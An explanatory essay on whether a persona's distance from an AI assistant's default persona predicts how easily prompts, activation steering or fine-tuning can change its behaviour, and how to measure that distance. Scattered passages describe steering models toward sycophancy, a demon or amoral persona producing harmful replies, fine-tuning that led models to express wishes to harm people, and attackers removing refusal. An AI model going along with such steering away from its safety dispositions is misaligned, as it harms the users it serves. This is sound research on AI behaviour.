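# Distance from a Model's Default Persona as a Predictor of Steerability

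## The question, and how an AI assistant's behavior is changed

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to answer as a management consultant. Very little has to change, because the assistant's replies are already orderly, polite and well informed, as a consultant's would be. If the user instead asks for a cruel king who despises everyone who comes to him for advice, the assistant has to drop its courtesy and helpfulness, and it has to stay cruel even when the next message is about a sick child.

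Researchers describe an AI assistant as having a default persona, the character it shows when no prompt or intervention steers it toward another. A consultant persona is close to that default, while a king persona is far from it. The distance hypothesis is that a persona's distance from the default predicts how hard it will be to change the model's behavior to match that persona.

One claim is that the further a behavior lies from the default persona, the stronger an intervention has to be to produce it. Depending on the method, a stronger intervention might mean a more insistent instruction, a larger change to the model's internal numbers, or longer training. The other claim is that a behavior far from the default is less stable once produced. It may fade over a long conversation, or stop when the user asks a question that doesn't suit the character. The model then returns to its default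 persona, which is called reversion.

Evidence for one of the two claims is not automatically evidence for the other. For example, one line of instruction might make an assistant sarcastic, but the sarcasm might be gone twenty messages later, while a habit that took thousands of training examples to instill might be permanent.

The question matters most for safety dispositions, meaning trained tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, honesty or accepting correction. If refusal sits near the center of the default persona and the hypothesis is right, an attacker has to push hard to remove it, and the resulting behavior will be unstable. That would be welcome, but a developer would face the same resistance when trying to remove sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) that has become part of the default. A developer may also have harmless reasons to want an un-assistant-like character,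 such as a simulated pupil who gets sums wrong so that trainee teachers can practice. If distance does predict steerability (how far, how easily and how cleanly an intervention can move a model toward a chosen behavior), a developer could measure the distance to estimate in advance how hard a change will be.

### Where the default persona comes from

An AI assistant is built on a large language model, which is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust the model to better predict what comes next in a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. Much of that text is by or about people, so predicting it well requires some model of people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the job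 himself. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them knows and wants. By the end of pretraining, the model can continue text in the voices of many characters, real and fictional, but none of them is its default yet.

Before post-training, a developer can already get a rough assistant out of a model by giving it the opening of a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant and having it write the assistant's next line. Post-training makes that character the default. Developers run the model on many such dialogues and adjust it so that helpful, accurate replies become more likely and harmful or useless ones less likely. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares this to picking one character out of a huge cast and placing it center stage. The model can still produce the other characters, which is why a prompt can get it to play a pirate or a king.

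Marks and colleagues credit this picture to earlier writers, among them Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous janus, who both wrote in 2022. They are also unsure how complete it is, because post-training may give a model goals that belong to no character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same theory, adds that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that more of it could make models less persona-like. This matters for the distance hypothesis because distance from the default makes good sense if the assistant is one character among many, all described by the same internal features. It is less clear that the consultant, the king and the assistant can be compared in this way if post-training builds something other than a character.

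Some evidence suggests that the assistant character is already present in a model after pretraining and can be selected from there. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had gone through pretraining only. The experimenter left the model's original parameters unchanged and added between 92,000 and 276,000 new numbers to its internal state as it ran. This was enough to make it follow instructions and refer to itself as an AI assistant. On a simple 25-task test, it came close to the post-trained version of the same model, though it often failed to stop at the end of its turn. The experiment covered only one small model, and recent pretraining text probably contains many chatbot transcripts, so the result does not show that the assistant character develops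 from human characters alone.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open models and concluded that post-training moves them into the assistant's region but holds them there only loosely.

### Activations, layers and vectors

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. Activations differ for every piece of text, unlike the model's weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed.

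A vector is a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. This picture is useful because many traits seem to correspond roughly to directions in that space. For instance, a model's activations tend to lie further along a particular direction when its answers are flattering than when they are frank.

To compare two arrows, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, which looks at direction and ignores length. Multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

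cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, (2, 0) and (3, 0) score 1, while (2, 0) and (0, 5) score 0. A high score does not prove that two behaviors go together. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studied seven behaviors in four models and found that the similarity of two directions only modestly predicted whether steering one behavior would also change the other.

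### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

Prompting changes the text the model reads. The instruction often goes into a system prompt, a standing message that comes before anything the user writes, and it can be as short as "You are" followed by a description. The model does not always follow the instruction. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model told to play a six-year-old, which answers "1,538 degrees Celsius" when asked for the melting point of iron.

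Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it generates text, without changing the prompt. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user proposes eating nothing but dessert at every meal. Llama 2 calls this a great idea when a sycophancy vector is added, but when the same vector is subtracted, it declines to recommend the diet and mentions sugar, calories and fat.

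Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it on further examples. It can also change the model's behavior in situations very different from those examples. Marks and colleagues discuss models that learned to write insecure code during fine-tuning and then, in unrelated conversations, expressed a desire to harm people.

Combining these methods can have a larger effect than using one alone. Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat on two-option questions about corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction. The model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt asking for the behavior, 0.83 with steering and 0.93 with both. They also fine-tuned the smaller 7B model on the same kind of question. It learned to pick the right letters, but fine-tuning for sycophancy did not carry over to free-form answers, whereas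 steering did.

The methods have no common unit for comparing the force of a line of instruction, a multiple of a vector and a thousand training examples. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) applies all three methods to the same 50 behaviors, but this design can compare only outcomes, namely how strongly the behavior appears and how coherent the text is. The claim about force therefore has to be tested within one method at a time.

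### How a steering vector is made and added

Most steering vectors come from a difference of means. A single question illustrates the version that Panickssery and colleagues introduced. One question in their corrigibility set is whether the model consents to being changed so that it speaks in more slang. Answer A is yes and answer B is no. The researchers run the question through the model once with A attached and once with B, and each time record the activation at one layer, at the position of the answer letter. Then they subtract the B activation from the A activation. Because the question is identical in both runs, most of what concerns its wording and topic cancels, and what remains relates to consenting or refusing.

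A single pair is noisy. The researchers therefore repeat the subtraction over a large set of questions and take the average:

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

h⁺ is the activation for the answer that shows the behavior, h⁻ is the activation for the opposite answer, and N is the number of pairs. The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, which explains the name. Raj used the same method with 204 pairs for corrigibility and 900 for sycophancy.

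To steer, one adds a multiple of v back at the same layer, for every token after the user's prompt:

h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength. A negative value pushes toward the opposite behavior.

A simplified example uses activations of two numbers instead of 4,096. If activations for consenting answers average (3, 1) and those for refusing answers average (1, 1), the difference v is (2, 0). With a steering strength of 1.5, an activation of (0.5, 4) on a new question becomes (0.5, 4) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3.5, 4). Steering changes only the first number because the two averages differ only in that number.

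Work on personality traits generally uses whole answers instead of single letters. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) prompt a model to show a trait in one set of answers and avoid it in another, average the activations over all the tokens of each answer, and subtract one group's mean from the other's. The difference is a persona vector, which they test at strengths from 0 to 2.5. The method's weakness is that the model must first produce the behavior. For the trait "evil", OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil answers, so there were no activations to average for that set.

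Activations are larger in some layers and models than in others, so an α of 2 can be a large push in one place and a small one in another. Raj therefore divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activations at that layer. If v is a tenth as long as a typical activation, an α of 2 is a push of 20 percent, a figure that can be compared across models. More strength doesn't always produce more of the behavior. On Llama 3.1 8B, Bas and Novak found that the target trait typically grew at first and then faded as strength rose, while the coherence of the text fell throughout.

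### Where the hypothesis comes from

No single study appears to state both claims and test them together. Dong and colleagues come closest, and they deserve credit for the claim about force, writing that "behaviors directly opposing the training objective require stronger intervention." They compute the model's next-token scores under the wanted system prompt and under a default prompt, then amplify the difference by an adjustable factor. This is not activation steering. The best factor was between 0.5 and 1 for formatting instructions, which suit an assistant well enough, and between 1 and 2 for tasks that conflict with the assistant's training, such as refusing every off-topic question.

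That is suggestive, but the plotted comparison uses two benchmarks that differ in many ways besides their distance from the default. The pattern is also less uniform than it sounds in the summary. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the smallest of the five models, the combined score for accepting on-topic questions and refusing the rest got worse as the factor rose.

The claim about fragility comes from more scattered sources. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) instructed three commercial models to be cold or sarcastic and tested whether the style would drift back toward the default over conversations of 100 user turns. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play characters from books and scripts, and compared each consequential choice the character made with what the same model did without the persona. When the two differed, the model's choice was more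 cautious. This limit on how far a character will go is related to fragility but distinct from it, because the characters did not fade. In linguistics, the theories of markedness (the contrast between ordinary and special forms) and audience design (the fitting of style to listeners) give reasons to expect both patterns.

When Zeng and colleagues steered two models along 53 traits, they got the largest gains on hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, none of which the models show by default. On its face, this is the opposite of what the claim about force predicts. It is partly because a trait that already scores 90 out of 100 cannot rise by 40. But the result also shows that a behavior absent from the default can still be easy to reach, so absence alone is a poor measure of distance. Lu and colleagues measure distance more directly with their Assistant Axis, the direction in activation space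 from the average of many role-played characters to the default assistant. Consultants lie near the assistant end, and ghosts and leviathans near the other.

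## Ways to measure distance from the default persona

Researchers can measure how far a behavior lies from the default persona in at least four ways. They can score how strongly the unsteered model already shows the behavior, calculate how improbable the behavior is for that model, locate it among the model's activations, or count grammatical features in the text. These measures can give different distances for the same character, so distance may predict steerability under one measure but not another.

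### Baseline expression

Baseline expression is how strongly a trait shows before any intervention. Researchers measure it by asking the unmodified model a fixed set of questions, having a second language model, the judge, score each answer, and averaging the scores. Lu and colleagues score traits from 0 (absent) to 100 (strongly present), with a separate label for refusals. For whole characters, they give 0 for a refusal, 1 if the model declines the role but offers related help, 2 if it still identifies as an AI but shows some of the character's attributes, and 3 if it plays the character fully.

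The distance is then the gap between the baseline score and the target score. If sarcasm averages 4 out of 100 and the target is 80, the distance is 76 points. This is easy to calculate and needs no access to the model's internals, but scores can't go below 0. A typical assistant scores about 0 for both pirate slang and praising murder, so the scores can't be used to measure which is further from the default persona.

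### Improbability under the unsteered model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprisal of a token x is the negative logarithm of its probability:

s(x) = −log₂ p(x)

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. For a whole reply of T tokens, one adds up the surprisals and divides by T, so that a long reply doesn't count as improbable just because it is long:

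S = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | everything before xₜ)

Researchers can measure distance from the default persona by calculating the surprisal (negative log probability) of an in-character reply under the same model without the character's instructions. Unlike a judge's score, which has a minimum, surprisal can increase without limit because the reply's probability can always be lower.

Surprisal belongs to one particular text. Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two whole distributions:

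D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

KL divergence compares P, the model's next-token probabilities with the character's prompt, to Q, its probabilities without the prompt. It equals the average surprisal of the character's tokens under the default model, minus their average surprisal under the prompted model. The subtraction removes the surprisal that comes from the character being erratic. A babbling jester, for example, is hard to predict even for a model that has the jester's prompt.

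Swapping P and Q changes the KL divergence, so a researcher has to choose one direction and use it consistently. KL divergence can also grow without limit if the character often uses a token that the default model almost never uses. For these reasons, *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares next-token probabilities with and without information about a person's identity, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. This measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two, gives the same result in both directions and cannot exceed 1 bit. In the high-divergence samples inspected, 20 tokens accounted for more than 90% of the total divergence. These tokens began content words associated with the identity, such as a film title. A pirate character may therefore look distant mainly because of a few words about ships and treasure.

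The same formula also works for outputs coarser than tokens. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies KL divergence to the 0-to-5 ratings that models gave on a moral questionnaire while playing 100 personas. The result measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a model that became kinder and one that became crueler could each end up the same number of bits from where it started.

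### Building the Assistant Axis

Measuring position in activation space takes more preparation. Lu and colleagues did it for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up 275 roles, from gamer and consultant to oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each. Under each prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. To capture the default persona, they also collected 1,200 answers to these questions with no system prompt or a neutral one like "Respond as yourself."

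A judge model then checked whether each answer was in character. The researchers discarded the failures and separated the answers in which the model fully became the character from those in which it still called itself an AI. For each group with at least ten answers, they averaged the model's activations at a middle layer over all answer tokens to get a role vector. Some roles produced two vectors, such as one for fully playing a robot and one for partially playing it, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

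The next step was principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in which a set of points varies. The procedure shifts the points so that their average is at zero, then finds the direction along which they vary most, called the first principal component. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components were enough to account for 70% of the variation among the role vectors.

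The first component separated fantastical roles from assistant-like ones, and the roles' positions on it were very similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92. The researchers rescaled each component so that its two most extreme roles were at 0 and 1. The default assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the rest of the top ten, where 0.50 is the exact middle. It is therefore extreme on the first component but fairly ordinary on the others, including one that in two of the models runs roughly from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers.

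The Assistant Axis itself comes from a simpler calculation, the difference of means that also produces most steering vectors:

a = m(default) − m(roles)

The first term is the average activation of the default answers, and the second is the average of all the fully played role vectors. Such a vector that contrasts two averages is known as a contrast vector. The position of any activation h along the axis is its projection:

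position(h) = (h · a) / ‖a‖

A character's distance is the default persona's position on the axis minus the character's. At the middle layer, the axis, which is a contrast vector, had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component in each of the three models. Lu and colleagues recommend using the contrast vector for replications because the first component is not guaranteed to correspond to the assistant persona, and it didn't correspond to it in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier relative of one of their models.

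Steering a model along the axis also changes its behavior. When prompted to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally said it was a language model called Qwen. When steered away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

Across 18,777 ordinary assistant replies, the persona components together explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies. This is a good reason to project activations onto an axis instead of taking the raw distance between them, which might mostly reflect differences in topic.

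It is also unclear whether the axis describes a speaker. When the researchers ran the in-character answers through the version of Gemma without post-training, the role vectors were almost identical to those from the post-trained version, with cosine similarities above 0.99. They take this as a sign that the dimensions of persona already exist after pretraining. A more modest reading also fits the result: role vectors may largely reflect the kind of text the model is processing, whoever wrote it.

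### Doubts about a straight line

Lu and colleagues think their assumption that the assistant persona corresponds to a linear direction is probably flawed. Some of the relevant information may be encoded nonlinearly, and some may be stored in the weights without appearing in the activations. They also suspect their list of roles misses some dimensions of persona. None of the three models they tested was a frontier or reasoning model.

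*PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) also supports the doubt about linearity. The paper mapped about 2,000 personas in each of three smaller models, subtracting the activations for a prompt with no persona so that every point is a deviation from the default. It then linked each persona to its nearest neighbors and measured distances along the links. These distances can be longer than the straight-line distances, just as a road around a mountain is longer than a straight line through it.

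Xu and colleagues compared the two distances on 10,000 sets of three personas. Each set had a reference persona, one from the 5% closest to it in behavior, and one from the furthest 20%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the straight-line distance correctly identified the more similar persona 62.1% of the time and the distance along the links 68.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Even the better measure was wrong on almost a third of the sets, which were meant to be clear cases.

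The map was also uneven, with professional personas such as teachers and engineers in dense clusters and fictional characters in isolated neighborhoods. If the same is true of larger models, a straight axis might work reasonably well for comparing a lawyer with a consultant but less well for a ghost and a pirate. The distance hypothesis makes its boldest predictions about fictional characters like these.

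A single direction may not be enough to measure this distance. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) studied three families of chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It found that the persona information recoverable from their activations increased with the number of dimensions used, up to about ten, and that plain cosine similarity did not reveal this information. The study did not examine the models' behavior, so it is unclear how much the extra dimensions matter for steering.

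### Difference in register

Linguists were measuring the distance between ways of speaking long before language models existed. *Why should we care about register?* (Chaves and Gerosa, 2021) adopts the linguist Douglas Biber's definition of register as the variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use, whereas style reflects the aesthetic preferences of a speaker or a period. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot guides tourists around Prague with sentences copied from a travel magazine. The facts may be right, but the chatbot is using the register of an article in a conversation.

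Biber's method starts from 67 features that a program can count, including pronouns, passive constructions, subordinate clauses and words that mark the writer's stance (summarized in *Neurobiber*, 2025). Some features tend to occur together. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common in fiction and rare in contracts. Biber used these patterns to derive six dimensions, including involved versus informational language, narrative versus non-narrative, and reference that depends on the situation ("over there") versus explicit reference. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its feature counts.

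Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, turn these scores into a distance. For each dimension d, they take the average difference between a human text and a model's version and divide it by a measure of how much two halves of the same human text differ:

b(d) = average difference(d) / standard error(d)

The overall distance is the length of the vector that these values form:

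B = √[b(1)² + b(2)² + … + b(6)²]

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, skip the six dimensions and compare the full sets of 67 counts. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, uses a function k that is near 1 for two texts with similar counts and near 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average k within set X + average k within set Y − 2 × average k between X and Y

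The result is zero if the texts in one set resemble each other no more than they resemble the texts in the other. Nieth and colleagues prefer this measure to KL divergence because KL divergence would require estimating the probability of every combination of counts. For next tokens, no estimate is needed because the model outputs the probabilities.

Both studies use human writing as the reference. To measure distance from the default persona, a researcher would use the assistant's default replies instead. Biber's features only become stable at around 400 tokens, so the researcher would also have to pool short chat replies.

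Milička and colleagues used human writing as the reference, but their results also suggest something about the default. They gave models up to GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet the first 500 words of a text and had them continue it, telling the chat models to keep the same manner and style. Most models still shifted toward informational language, explicit reference and less abstraction, although some stayed very close to the original. The models barely shifted on the narrative dimension, so storytelling may be closer to the default register than casual, situation-bound talk is, even when the characters are nothing like an assistant.

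### The cruel king through all four measures

Suppose a user writes, "My sister isn't speaking to me. What should I do?" By default, the model offers sympathy and a few suggestions. When prompted to play a cruel king, it orders the user out of the throne room.

For baseline expression, the judge scores contempt in a batch of default replies and in the king's replies. The default replies average 2 out of 100 and the king's replies score 90, so the distance is 88 points.

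For improbability, imagine that a reply can begin with only two words, "Sorry" and "Silence". The default model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the model with the king's prompt gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The surprisal of "Silence" for the default model is −log₂ 0.01, or 6.6 bits. The KL divergence is

D(king‖default) = 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.01) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.99) ≈ 5.06 − 0.46 = 4.6 bits

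In the other direction, D(default‖king), it is only 2.2 bits.

To measure distance by position in activation space, suppose each activation has two numbers. The default persona's activations average (4, 1) and the roles' activations average (1, 1), so the axis from the roles to the default is (3, 0), and an activation's position along it is its first number. If the king's activation is (0.5, −3), its distance from the default is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. A consultant at (3.5, 1) would be 0.5 away.

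Suppose the king's speech differs in register from the default replies by 3 units on the involved dimension, because it is full of "you" and present-tense verbs, and by 4 units on overt persuasion. If it matches them on the other four dimensions, the total distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

A pirate persona that gives the same kindly advice as the default assistant, but in pirate speech, still has a contempt score of 2. But if the default model begins a reply with "Arr" one time in a thousand, the surprisal of that opening is about 10 bits. That is more than for the king's "Silence", so the friendly pirate is further from the default than the tyrant when distance is measured by surprisal.

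### Where the measures come apart

Lu and colleagues compared each role vector with Qwen's default activation and found that the pirate, the poet and the comedian were among the least similar. These characters talk in ways that are unusual for an assistant, but they aren't harmful in themselves.

The axis cannot separate good characters from bad ones at the same distance either. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, but a model that has just played a demon is more likely to answer a harmful request. In the two-number example, the demon might be next to the king at (0.5, −3) and the angel at (0.5, 3), and the axis measures only the first number. This is not necessarily a flaw for the distance hypothesis, since an angel could take as much effort to produce as a demon. But anyone who uses distance to warn of harm needs a separate measure of what the character is like.

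Distance in style can also differ from distance in identity. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Many Are My Names*, using a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 3 4B, a small model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks each activation down into a few directions from a long learned list. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something recognizable, such as a gritty tone or the topic of dogs. The researchers collected 42,500 short outputs in three settings: the model answered emotional messages as the default assistant, answered them as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher named Jane, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote stories with characters in them. They then steered the model in both directions with each of the features they kept, to find out what it did.

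Role-play shared features with both default replies and stories. At the middle of the three layers the researchers analyzed, 44 of the selected features were clearly present in both role-play and default replies, 14 in both role-play and stories, and only 7 in both default replies and stories. One feature, which makes the model comfort the user and validate their feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of the samples for the default assistant and for each of the four characters, including the dog. In stories, nearly all the features for the assistant's habits and identity were inactive.

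Role-play and storytelling share a group of features that Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode. Strengthening these features makes the text more literary and more fully in character, while weakening them brings back an assistant that comments on the story or role from outside. One of the features was active in 7.7% of default replies, more than 90% of each character's replies, and all user-requested stories. A role-played character in this model is therefore closer to the assistant with an immersive state and some new traits added than to a replacement for the assistant. If larger models work the same way, a king the model plays in a chat is closer to the default persona than a king in a story it writes, even if both speak the same lines.

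The character closest to the assistant depends on which features one counts. Jane was closest in tone and subject matter, sharing about twice as many features with the assistant as chance would predict. At the deepest layer, the robot shared only about a third as many as chance would predict, but the features for the assistant's own habits and identity were strongest in the robot. Jane would therefore presumably rank nearest on a measure of register, though the robot might on a measure of self-description. The study covers only four characters and 50-token replies, and its counts depend on thresholds the researchers chose, but they confirmed the main pattern in Llama 3.1 8B.

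### Whether there is a single default

All four measures assume a single default persona. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested this assumption in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* by building a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. They used translated prompts and a smaller set of 30 roles and 50 questions. The smaller set did little harm, judging by their English axis, which had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original.

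The other 30 axes were less similar to the English axis, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish and averaging 0.743. Two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili runs 0.886, so noise does not explain the gap. Languages with less text on the web tended to have axes less similar to the English one (a rank correlation of 0.774). Similarity of vocabulary to English did not account for this. Most of the axes still had an end recognizable as an assistant, with words such as "recommendations" and "policies".

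In languages with little text on the web, the default persona was also closer to the role-playing end of the English axis. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a smaller push could therefore move the model fully into a role in these languages, which is the distance hypothesis applied to languages. They checked this on harmful replies the model gave while playing an amoral character. These replies lay 0.080 from the default in languages with plenty of web text and 0.057 in those with little, measured relative to the usual size of the activations.

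That comparison covers only eight languages, and the researchers measured every distance along the English axis. The Swahili and English axes have a cosine similarity of 0.378, so a movement along the Swahili axis appears only 38% as long when measured along the English one. Distances could look short in languages like Swahili just because their axes point in a very different direction from the English one.

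The length of each language's own axis, which is the gap between the default and the average role, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on English. This gap was also smaller in languages with less text, with a correlation of 0.904, or 0.820 after dividing by the typical size of the activations. In those languages, the default assistant does seem less distinct from the characters it can play.

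Chinese is an exception. It has a great deal of text on the web, and its axis was the longest, but the cosine similarity with the English axis was only 0.62. Qwen comes from a Chinese company, and the researchers suggest that its Chinese-speaking assistant may include some rule-following that the English-speaking one lacks. They could not check this without the training data, and no native speakers reviewed the translations. The main trends also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B.

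A character's distance from the default can therefore change when the user switches languages, even though the model and the character's description stay the same. An experimenter who wants to know how hard it is to turn a Swahili-speaking assistant into a cruel king has to measure the distance in Swahili.

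## Markedness in linguistics and what it predicts

Linguistics offers a possible reason why a behavior far from the default persona should need more force or break more easily, while measuring the distance does not explain this. Many linguistic options come in pairs. Speakers use the ordinary option, called unmarked, unless something calls for the special one, called marked. If the default persona is unmarked and a cruel king is marked, both claims of the distance hypothesis might follow from patterns that linguists already know.

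### From German consonants to conversation

Nikolai Trubetzkoy developed the idea of markedness in the 1930s to describe speech sounds. Some pairs of sounds differ in a single property that one has and the other lacks. For example, the vocal cords vibrate for d but not for t. Trubetzkoy called such a property a mark.

To find the marked member of a pair, Trubetzkoy looked for places where a language suspends the contrast, which linguists call neutralization. German speakers pronounce *Rad* (wheel) and *Rat* (advice) the same way, with a t at the end. The two words sound different again in *Rades* (of the wheel) and *Rates* (of the advice), where the consonant no longer ends a syllable. Because t is the sound that remains when the contrast is lost, t is unmarked and d is marked. As Haspelmath (2006) explains in *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)*, the sounds alone could not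 have settled this. The t is usually tenser than the d, so one could equally call t the sound marked for tenseness.

Roman Jakobson applied the idea to meaning. The Russian word *oslica* means a female donkey, while *osël* can mean either a male donkey or a donkey of any sex. The unmarked word, here *osël*, can thus mean the opposite of the marked word or leave the contrast open. Bybee's *Markedness* gives an English example, "The cow is a domestic animal", where the singular doesn't refer to one particular cow. The unmarked form is also the most likely to have no ending, like "cow" compared with "cows".

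Joseph Greenberg counted how often marked and unmarked forms occur. In Sanskrit, Latin, Russian and French texts, he found about three singular nouns for every plural. The present tense was more common than other tenses, and active verbs were more common than passive ones. He concluded that in grammar and vocabulary, frequency explained the other properties of unmarked forms, and he suggested defining "unmarked" as "more frequent".

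A listener can also draw conclusions from a speaker's choice of a marked expression. In *Economy and Redundancy in a Dualistic Model of Natural Language*, Horn compares "Black Bart killed the sheriff" with "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die". The first sentence suggests a direct killing, such as a shooting. The second is longer, so a listener will assume that the speaker had a reason to avoid "killed", perhaps that Bart sent the sheriff into an ambush. Horn calls this the division of pragmatic labor. The short, ordinary expression is used for typical cases and the roundabout one for the rest. Similarly, "pale red" suggests a shade that isn't quite pink.

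The inference depends on context. Horn cites a newspaper report that mentioned "four other male spouses" when describing a course for diplomats' partners. These men were simply husbands, and the longer phrase made sense because most of the spouses were women.

Carol Myers-Scotton used markedness to explain why bilingual people switch languages. According to a summary of her *A Theoretical Introduction to the Markedness Model* (1999), speakers associate each kind of situation with an unmarked language or variety, and can choose a marked one to renegotiate the balance of power. For example, if a customer and a bank clerk would normally use the national language, a customer who switches to a home language they share is asking to be treated as a neighbor.

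### Four premises and their predictions

Applying markedness to AI assistants takes four premises, each of which an experimenter could test separately.

The premise is that the default persona is the unmarked option. The default persona appears by definition when the prompt asks for no other character, so its appearance there isn't evidence that it is unmarked. Jakobson's observation provides a better test, because it implies that an unmarked assistant's habits should turn up in other characters more often than theirs turn up in the assistant. An experimenter could ask the default assistant and the cruel king the same questions, then compare how often the king is courteous with how often the assistant is cruel. The comforting feature that Danilov and colleagues found in all four of their characters fits the premise, but those characters were answering emotional messages, which might make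 any character more comforting.

Another premise is that the unmarked option returns when the context is weak. Phonologists call a version of this the emergence of the unmarked. *Dependencies in phonology* describes how some constraints preserve a word's original form, and how markedness decides the outcome when those constraints are absent. In the analogy, a character prompt corresponds to these constraints.

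This premise predicts the direction of failure. If an experimenter gradually weakens the king prompt by shortening it or burying it under unrelated text, the failed replies should sound like the assistant, not like a pirate or a confused mixture. The same unrelated text should not turn a default assistant into a king. If mistakes are equally common in both directions, the premise is wrong. Whether characters revert over long conversations is a related question, but lengthening a conversation changes more than the strength of the prompt.

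The claim about force assumes that marked options need a positive cue, and it predicts that the smallest cue that produces a character is larger for more marked characters. Trubetzkoy's original contrast, however, has only two values. Read strictly, it predicts that the consultant and the king both need a cue, but not that the king needs a bigger one. The distance hypothesis requires degrees of markedness, which Greenberg added later when he treated the plural as more marked than the singular, and the dual (a form for exactly two things) as more marked than the plural. Measuring the smallest effective steering strength for many characters could decide between these readings. If markedness has degrees, that strength should rise steadily with distance, whereas if it has two values, the strength should jump once, between the default and everything else.

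The last premise is that marked options carry extra meaning. If a model has learned this from human text, a request for an unusual style should change more than the style. For example, a model asked only for slang might also write as if the user were young, express stronger opinions or leave out warnings. An experimenter could test this by rewriting the slang reply and the default reply in the same neutral prose and comparing their content. This premise concerns the side effects of steering, so it could be true even if behaviors far from the default were neither harder to produce nor less stable.

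### Haspelmath's objection

Haspelmath argues that linguists should stop using the word "markedness". He finds twelve senses of it in the literature. A marked form may, for example, have an extra ending, be hard to pronounce, take more mental effort, or be rare in texts or across languages. These properties often occur together, but not always, and a linguist who establishes one can easily end up assuming another.

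He also argues that more specific causes explain the facts better, most importantly frequency. English speakers say "egg" for a hen's egg and "ostrich egg" for an ostrich's because they talk about hens' eggs far more often. Frequent expressions become shorter than rare ones, which get an extra word. Calling "ostrich egg" marked adds nothing to this explanation.

Unmarked words also appear where the contrast is suspended, as when people ask "How deep is it?" about shallow water, so their being unmarked could explain their frequency rather than the reverse. But Haspelmath thinks questions like this are far too few to account for the gap in the English figures he cites, where "deep" occurs 97 times per million words and "shallow" 15 times.

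Haspelmath's discussion of neutralization is the most damaging to the analogy with assistants. The premise about weak context assumes that the ordinary option returns. Following the linguist William Croft, Haspelmath reports that this doesn't happen consistently across languages. When a person's sex is unknown, some languages use the masculine, while others, such as Jarawara in Brazil, use the feminine. English uses the plural "they" for one person of unknown gender, although plurals are rarer than singulars. Even the German t has a phonetic explanation, since the contrast between d and t is harder to maintain at the end of a syllable. So even if the assistant is by far a model's most frequent character, it doesn't follow that a model playing a king will revert to the assistant as the context weakens.

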